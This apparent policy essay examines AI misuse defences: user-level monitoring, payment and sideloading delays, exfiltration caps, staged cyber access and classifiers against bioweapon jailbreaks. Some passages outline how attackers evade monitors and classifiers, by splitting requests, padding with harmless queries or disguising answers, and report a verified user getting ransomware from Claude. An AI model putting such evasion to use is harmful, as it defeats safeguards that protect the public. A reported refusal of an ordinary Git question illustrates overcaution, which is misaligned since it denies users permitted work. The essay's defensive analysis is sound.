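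Its penalties for repeated suspicious requests also escalate from a temporary suspension to a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the police. If the police investigate, they can stop someone who would get around a ban by opening a new account.

Clymer and colleagues admit a second weak point besides harms that take only a few requests. Their argument depends on the harm taking days or weeks of work with the assistant, and they leave faster attacks as an open question. If a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within a few days, a response that took a month would be too slow. A developer facing such a threat has to rely on the safeguard to block the attack, or not offer the ability at all.

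### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A company can't respond to an attack until it notices it, and many attacks consist of requests that look ordinary on their own. A fraudster who wants a remote job under a false identity might ask for a covering letter and, a few days later, for help with an interview question, just as honest applicants do every day. The request for a letter becomes suspicious only when the same person has asked for forty letters under different names.

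Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that attackers can often get substantial help from a well-protected model by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. Their example of a fake job applicant comes from a report on real misuse.

They then tested how well a defender could spot this. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but the split-up questions remained harder to detect.

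Brown and colleagues therefore tried judging users instead of single requests. The obvious method, having a classifier read each user's most recent requests together, worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. But an attacker could defeat it by asking so many ordinary questions that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. The improved version gives the classifier up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history.

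| Classifier | AUC for single requests | AUC for a user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more, probably because recognising a plan in 30 scattered questions takes some reasoning. Today's leading models are much more capable than either, so a company could well do better now. However, when attackers mixed in enough harmless questions, false positives rose sharply for every classifier tested. The scores also don't measure how many useful answers an attacker would have collected before being flagged.

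False positives annoy honest users and slow the response to real attacks. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and its monitor flags 80% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 80 attackers and about 50,000 honest users. If each case takes ten minutes to review, 100 people working eight hours a day would need more than ten days to review them all. An attacker near the back of the queue could finish a week-long project before anyone reviewed the case.

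Monitoring of this kind works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that it can. The company also has to keep records for long enough, as Anthropic does by storing them for 30 days with Fable 5. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts or companies leaves only part of the pattern in each. Separate chats on one account shouldn't cause this problem, though, and a company that judges each chat on its own ignores evidence it already has.

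### Waiting periods for payments, phones and apps

Banks use delay in a way that closely fits the timing rule. A British bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to hold a suspicious payment for longer. According to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the original deadline. It can then wait up to three more days, but no longer than it needs to decide whether to pay. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, describes the total as up to four business days.

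The rule targets fraud in which criminals trick people into sending them money. The UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that banks may need the extra time to contact the customer or other people involved. Banks have a financial reason to do so, since a separate requirement to reimburse victims began the same month.

The bank can hold a payment only if it already suspects fraud, so the extra days all come after detection, and most honest customers never wait. The hold fails if the bank suspects nothing. It can also fail if the bank calls and the customer, coached by the fraudster, insists the payment is genuine.

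Apple's Stolen Device Protection guards against a thief who watches somebody type a passcode and then takes the phone. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, changing the Apple account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and then a second scan. The scans are the main barrier, and the wait gives the owner time to notice the loss and mark the phone as lost from another device. Most people would notice that their phone was missing within an hour, unless they were asleep.

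Google makes Android users wait a day before they can allow apps from unverified developers, even when nobody suspects anything. In the autumn of 2026, it began requiring app developers to verify their identity. To install apps from developers who haven't, users must first change a setting through what Google calls the advanced flow. According to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026), the user finds the option in the developer settings, unlocks it with the phone's screen lock, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

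Google's *Android developer verification* explains that scammers often stay on the phone and coach a frightened victim through the security warnings. Restarting the phone ends the call and cuts off any remote access. The one-day wait then gives the victim time to think or ask someone for help.

This wait makes detection more likely, although it resembles the kind of delay that the IAEA doesn't count because it comes before anyone has detected a crime. The victim is best placed to recognise the scam, but can't do so while a stranger is shouting about an arrest warrant. A day later, a daughter or a colleague may have heard the story and recognised it as a scam. The wait fails to protect the victim if the scammer calls back the next day and the victim still believes the story.

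The wait also applies only once to anyone who chooses the indefinite option. A scammer who reaches that person a year later has to get them past a warning, but not another wait. People can also avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer using ADB, a developer tool that Google exempts.

The verification rules themselves took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, as Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reports. For now they cover apps from participating stores. Google plans to expand them worldwide from January 2027 and eventually to every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. It is too early to know whether the wait reduces fraud. Many users dislike it already. When Android Authority polled its readers after Google announced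 the plan, 79% thought that it hurt Android's openness or was overkill. (These readers are keener on installing unusual apps than most people who own a phone.)

An AI company could copy either approach. Delaying every answer by a day would ruin a chatbot, but the company could hold only the requests that its classifiers flag, as a bank does, and have a reviewer decide whether to answer them. This would suit a researcher who can wait a day for a protocol, but it would work badly if 50,000 flagged requests were waiting for review.

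### Slowing the theft of a model

A rate limit can protect well against theft of a closed model's files because the files are so large. This is true even though the theft looks like a clear single-success harm, since one complete copy is enough.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up one byte, so its files total one terabyte. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the developer capped outbound data at one megabyte a second, the same theft would take nearly 12 days. The thief would gain little from stopping halfway, since half a model is probably useless.

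Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits of this kind around its models. The limits have to leave room for customers' answers, which go out through the same connections, but text takes up little space. Ten million answers a day at five kilobytes each come to 50 gigabytes. A thief who hid the stolen data by adding only a tenth to that traffic would need 200 days to take one terabyte. A company that sends out far more data, such as images and video, would have to set a looser cap or separate this traffic from the computers that hold the model.

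Thieves can shorten the delay from 12 days to three by compressing the model to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. They might also use an administrator's account to raise the cap, or bypass it by carrying the files out on a disk. Twelve days is more than enough time to investigate an odd stream of data, but the cap helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic.

### When agents attack in minutes

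AI agents reduce *P* by doing in minutes what used to take a person days. Some of the spies who used ARTEX gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting a victim. In November 2025 Anthropic described an earlier spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work, often making several requests a second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping that operation, banning accounts as it found them. Ten days is quick for an investigation but very slow compared with the attack.

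In the 9 minutes and 10 seconds of Schwartau's network example, an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on their speed, even if the defender is equally fast each time. A person who makes one attempt a minute gets nine attempts. If each has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.9%. An agent that makes two attempts a second gets 1,100 attempts, and its chance is 67%.

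A rate limit can remove this advantage. If the service allows one attempt a minute, the agent is back to nine attempts and a 0.9% chance, at least until it uses more accounts. Limits that looked almost pointless against a patient attacker can therefore be very useful against a fast one, provided that someone responds while the limit holds. They don't help against an attack that needs only a few attempts, or one where the agent runs on the attacker's own computers and doesn't need the defender's service.

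The defender can also automate the response. If software suspends accounts as soon as it flags them, *R* drops from days to seconds. But in the example with a million users, it would also suspend 50,000 honest people before anyone reviewed their cases. A company can reduce the damage by leaving bans to human reviewers and automating only steps it can easily reverse, such as slowing an account down or sending its requests to a weaker model. Honest users who are flagged would then get worse service temporarily instead of losing their accounts.

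Detecting misuse and responding to it afterward is too slow when the first answer does the damage. In that case, the company has to stop the answer before the user sees it, which only a block can do.

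## Staged and verified access as time for defenders to prepare

A block on a hosted model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until somebody releases a model with the same ability and no effective block. Until then, the developer can give defenders access to it. If software makers get a powerful hacking model five months before criminals get an equivalent, they have five months to find and fix the flaws that the criminals would have used.

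In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model files and adding safeguards. Toner agrees with them about the danger but thinks their approach would fail in the long run and take away a lot of freedom in the meantime.

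### The premises

New abilities usually appear first in a few very expensive models, whose developers can decide who uses them. Others then catch up, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

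A government could keep restricting the most advanced models at any given time, since few organisations can afford to build them. But the level of capability needed to help a novice attack a power grid stays the same, and more people can afford to build a model that reaches it each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some. Real nuclear controls have been very costly even without this problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that they were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

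The other premises are that somebody recognises the danger early and that defenders can put a defence in place before the buffer runs out, one that still works afterwards. As in a slower version of Schwartau's timing rule, the buffer must last longer than the time it takes to notice the new ability plus the time it takes to prepare for it. Toner thinks developers can improve the odds by delaying the release of open equivalents, and researchers can do so by forecasting an ability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

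Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change who has an ability from adaptation, which reduces the damage once people have it. Adaptation can work at three points. Against phishing, for example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to spot fraudulent emails, or plant false documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful. Staged access only changes who has an ability, so it has little lasting value unless somebody adapts in the meantime.

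Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 1,500 a month. If attackers get an equivalent model after seven months, defenders will have repaired them all, but if they get it after four, 4,000 will remain. Repairing the other 6,000 still removes most of the opportunities for a criminal who needs a constant supply of victims. But an attacker who needs only one way into one company may well find it among the flaws that are left.

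### How long the lag is

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and several simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

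The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged it similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

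| Source and test | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of many tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months. Barry's figure is at the top of that range, so it is too early to say that the gap is still shrinking. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws. But Epoch AI thinks CyberGym is now too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI puts less weight on its simulated networks because it has only a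 few and they contain no defenders who might notice the attack.

Open models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of finishing, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as the others.

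### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The biggest trial of the adaptation argument so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) entirely on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in credits to use the model. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

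How much a head start with this model was worth depends on how far ahead the model was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

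They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

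Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work is in sorting the results. A model that can build an exploit can show that a flaw is real and how serious it is, so engineers waste less time on harmless ones. That matters because the 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and someone still has to repair each one. The rise in disclosures is a rough sign that many were repaired, since companies often disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it.

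The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's files for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It then released the files for anyone to download. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The two-week delay was much shorter than the nine months for which OpenAI held back the full GPT-2.

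Five months is also shorter than expected from the earlier figures. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models usually trail by four to seven, an open equivalent should have taken 11 to 14 months. The gap may be shorter partly because GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work but less well. Barry's estimate, counted back from August, puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. This should not reassure defenders much, because attackers need only a model that is good enough for the systems they want to attack.

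In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that the restriction prevented a disaster. Some weeks after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of unusual harm and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. In late October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called Black October, made him more nervous about that view, but he largely stands by it.

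We would expect the quiet weeks if Mythos-level hacking was less dangerous than people feared, but also if Glasswing had already removed many of the worst flaws, so they don't show which is true. Black October suggests that five months was not long enough to finish the work. It doesn't show that the head start failed, because a surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do.

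### How a published fix helps attackers

A software fix doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their computer, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it in the next version. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to study the published fixes and attack the version people were still using.

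It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, and the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed.

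These results support the objection that a head start is wasted if people are slow to install fixes. A defender may have had months to find a flaw, but once the fix is public, only a day or two remains to get it installed. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a public fix waited the whole week for release, an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would make an open-source project less open.

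Many other systems take far longer to update than a browser. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment, and some old devices no longer get updates. The useful preparation for those devices is often to disconnect them or limit what they can reach. Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include teaching critical infrastructure operators about the coming threat and planning how to recover from a major attack.

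### How verified access works

After the first stage of a release, verified access admits more people based on who they are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why a developer might want this. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to evade vaccines, and a classifier that reads only the question can't tell them apart.

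In Wybitul's design, the developer defines categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires. As the model begins to answer, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and continues only if they meet the requirement. Users need no credentials for ordinary questions, and the system refuses clearly harmful ones regardless of who asks.

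Verified access should make it harder to split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, because each technical piece would require the same credentials as the whole. It won't help with pieces so ordinary that they fall outside every category requiring credentials. Credentials also show where a person works, not what they intend. Wybitul acknowledges the loss of privacy and unequal access, and leaves open which credentials should count.

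Anthropic has built a system of this kind for cybersecurity. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers, all of which include the newer Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
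| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with professional testers | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and must confirm that they have certain security controls, including background checks for the upper two tiers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

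Every tier prohibits some uses, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so verified members get no extra help with biology. By default, Anthropic stores what members send and its staff can review requests that automated systems flag, although some organisations are exempt from storage.

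Members of the lowest tier must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use such long-lived keys at all. The extortionists who used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks would have lost it within a week under the seven-day rule.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber likewise ties more permissive help to a user's identity and record. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable in June. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest specialised model, to a small group of approved customers in its Daybreak Red program, with the rest of the program to follow.

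According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates it "Critical", the level its framework reserves for potentially catastrophic attacks by a single actor. To prevent such attacks, OpenAI is relying on its choice of customers as well as on the model's refusals. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla considered highly severe, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

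Security professionals have complained both that the safeguards stop ordinary work and that verification is too weak. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Claude refused a question about settings in Git, a common tool for managing code. Helton applied to an earlier, single-tier version of Anthropic's program and got approval within days. Claude then wrote ransomware for Helton, which the approval specifically excluded.

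One person's experience in April shows a weakness in the design, though it is little evidence of how often this happens now. If a developer loosens the block for verified users, protection depends on choosing those users well and noticing when one misbehaves. Helton compares this to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are, learn what is normal for them and watch the risky ones more closely. Identity checks also give criminals something to lose if they use their real names, whether with a bank or an AI company.

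### Leaks and exclusion

Giving more people early access gives attackers more ways to get it. Suppose 50 organisations have access for five months, and each has a 1% chance in any month of letting an outsider into its account. The chance of at least one leak is then about 92%. The harm depends on whether the outsider gets the model's files or only the use of an account. In 2023 Meta gave researchers its Llama model on request, and somebody put the files online a week later, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Meta couldn't take them back. Glasswing's members used a hosted model and didn't receive its files, so Anthropic could end an outsider's access by closing the leaked account.

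The results are harder to protect. An attacker who obtained a list of serious, unrepaired flaws wouldn't need the model at all. Anthropic's rules for companies that test their clients' systems reduce this risk a little, because the clients get a finished report and never see what the model wrote. But the tester still has the raw results, so the safest protection is to repair the flaws quickly.

Another objection is that early access favours large firms. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts GLM-5.3's temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release but accept that defenders can also benefit from it.

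Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. In April only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by October an independent researcher or a volunteer open-source maintainer could apply for access to its successors and expect an answer in two days. The higher tiers are still easier for established companies to reach. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

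People without early access also benefit when those who have it repair widely used software. Mozilla's fixes, for example, protect around 200 million Firefox users. But such repairs don't help a company whose weak point is software it wrote itself. The attacker in South Korea got in through the financial companies' side systems, which a software maker with early access to Mythos would have had no reason to examine. The companies needed to test these systems themselves or pay somebody who could.

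### Why biology gains less from a head start

Software is unusually easy to repair. Mozilla can send a finished fix to millions of computers within days at almost no extra cost. By contrast, even at record speed, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to get from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations in Europe and North America. More than a million people had died by then, and most of the world had to wait much longer for a dose.

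The biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed a different approach in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected thousands of people to soon have the skill to start a pandemic, and argued that society should delay them while it built defences that work against any virus. The delay would come from screening orders for synthetic DNA, making laboratories liable for disasters, and agreeing a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics. To detect outbreaks, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in samples taken regularly, so that even an unknown virus would stand out as it spread. The defences would include much better protective equipment for essential workers and lights that destroy airborne viruses without harming people.

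Esvelt's treaty shows why biology can't simply copy Project Glasswing. Software companies search for their own flaws because they can repair what they find. A similar search for the most dangerous viruses would produce a list of weapons long before anyone could protect people against them. In biology, early access is more useful for work that doesn't create such a list, like designing broad vaccines or improving the software that screens DNA orders.

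The difference in timing is just as large. Open models may be no further behind in biology than in hacking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both, and the model refused none of the risky biology tasks in the test. (These tasks measure knowledge and reasoning, but building a weapon also takes laboratory skills.) A five-month head start might be enough to improve DNA screening or add to a stockpile of masks, but it isn't enough to develop a universal flu vaccine or put germicidal lights in most public buildings.

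Toner therefore thinks the work should begin as soon as anyone can foresee the danger, and that people can already foresee it for known pathogens. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together or somebody finds a way to make already released models much more capable. A short buffer leaves some flaws unrepaired in cybersecurity, and in biology it could run out before the main defences exist.

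## Help with biological weapons: why developers block, and how firmly

If a head start gives defenders too little time to prepare for an engineered pandemic, developers have to keep the most useful help away from attackers for as long as they can. The argument for blocking that help outright is that a pathogen spreading from person to person could kill millions of people, nobody could undo the harm, and one successful attacker would be enough to cause it. A safeguard that stopped 99 attackers out of 100 might therefore still not prevent the disaster.

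The first premise is true of the worst pathogens but not of every biological weapon. A toxin, for example, can't spread from one victim to the next. The third premise is true of attackers, since one finished weapon is enough to cause the harm. A single answer from an AI model is very rarely enough to finish a weapon, so the premise should not be read as a claim about answers, though it is easy to mistake for one.

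### How many answers a weapon takes

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the specialists said weapons projects demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently contain a step where people get stuck. AI could contribute mainly by helping repeatedly over a long period. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory practice, which a chatbot can't supply. For most attackers, then, the harm from a model's help accumulates over time.

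Anthropic's safeguards often withhold single facts that anyone can look up, but they aren't designed for that. Anthropic's main concern is universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker's project needs 60 good answers and 2% of harmful requests get through. The attacker would have to make about 3,000 requests, and the roughly 2,940 failures would give Anthropic many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak that worked 90% of the time, the attacker would need only about 67 requests, and about seven would fail.

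The jailbreak must also leave the model able to give good answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well Opus 4 answered very difficult multiple-choice science questions under two jailbreaks. Its score dropped from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%.

If a project needed ten correct answers, a model with a 74% success rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time. The chance would be below 0.1% at a 49% success rate and roughly 1 in 80,000 at 32%. A real attacker could check some answers elsewhere or ask again, so the odds wouldn't fall that far. Still, a jailbreak that ruins the answers is much less dangerous than one that doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the large difference between the two jailbreaks because it suggests that attackers could find others that do less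 damage to the model's abilities.

The number of requests is also a worse guide to danger than it used to be. In 2026, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. A few years ago, the same help might have taken weeks of separate questions. As models do more with each instruction, the time a project takes will depend more on the laboratory work and less on the conversation, and developers will have fewer requests in which to spot a dangerous one.

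### How Anthropic builds the block

Like other developers, Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and then adds classifiers. To train the classifiers, the company writes what it calls a constitution, which describes prohibited uses, acceptable uses that resemble them, and clearly harmless uses. It generates artificial examples of all three, from which the classifiers learn to tell them apart.

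Other classifiers check conversations afterwards. They can be more accurate because no user is waiting, but by then the user already has the answer. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and has contractors look for jailbreaks on black markets. When it learns of one, it generates many variations and retrains its classifiers on them. In 2025 Anthropic expected this to take days to weeks, longer than the 24 hours that Clymer and colleagues assumed for their hypothetical developer. A novice who could use three answers a day would collect all 60 in 20 days, one day before a three-week repair was finished.

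Some scientists need the help that the classifiers block. Since 2025, Anthropic has exempted a few users from them after its staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with the company's rules.

The classifiers now need much less computing power and refuse far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version that followed cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse a further 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public bounty programme, participants found one universal jailbreak.

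That version checked questions and answers separately. Attackers could therefore scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question, which increased the compute required by another 50%. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total.

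In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes while producing an answer. The whole system adds only about 1% to computing costs. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

Testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next table shows how many serious weaknesses they found, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

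| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe first, probe and classifier second | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the last version had been no better than the first, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness. The stronger evidence is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last version in over 1,700 hours of work. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)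 reports that government testers from CAISI and AISI also found universal jailbreaks for earlier versions. Anthropic showed these testers the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers don't see.

OpenAI uses similar layers, which its *Path to Astra* describes for hacking: the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of anything that gets through. With GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

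### What happens when a model reaches a risk threshold

Developers decide how strong the block must be by comparing a model's abilities with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic's first biological threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use a weapon. A model that reaches it must have safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Overall, Anthropic's policy aims to keep the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level.

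OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold, called High, for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also based on acceptable risk. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set their own criteria for what is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria with a margin of safety.

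None of the three requires a developer to stop every harmful answer. That makes sense if building a weapon takes dozens of answers, and no developer could meet a stricter requirement while universal jailbreaks exist. But each company judges only its own risk. Suppose five companies each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that their model contributes to a catastrophe. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 5%. No company has agreed to that level of risk, and the public might well reject it.

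Tests also often can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, it hadn't established that the model had reached its threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it met that threshold. This caution is sensible because a company can later relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given.

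Anthropic has a higher threshold for help with novel weapons, which its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the recently updated parts of its policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that in September the company judged Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next tier. The evidence came from automated tests, attacks by experts, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

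### Whether the help makes a difference

The most direct evidence suggests that AI didn't help novices much in 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

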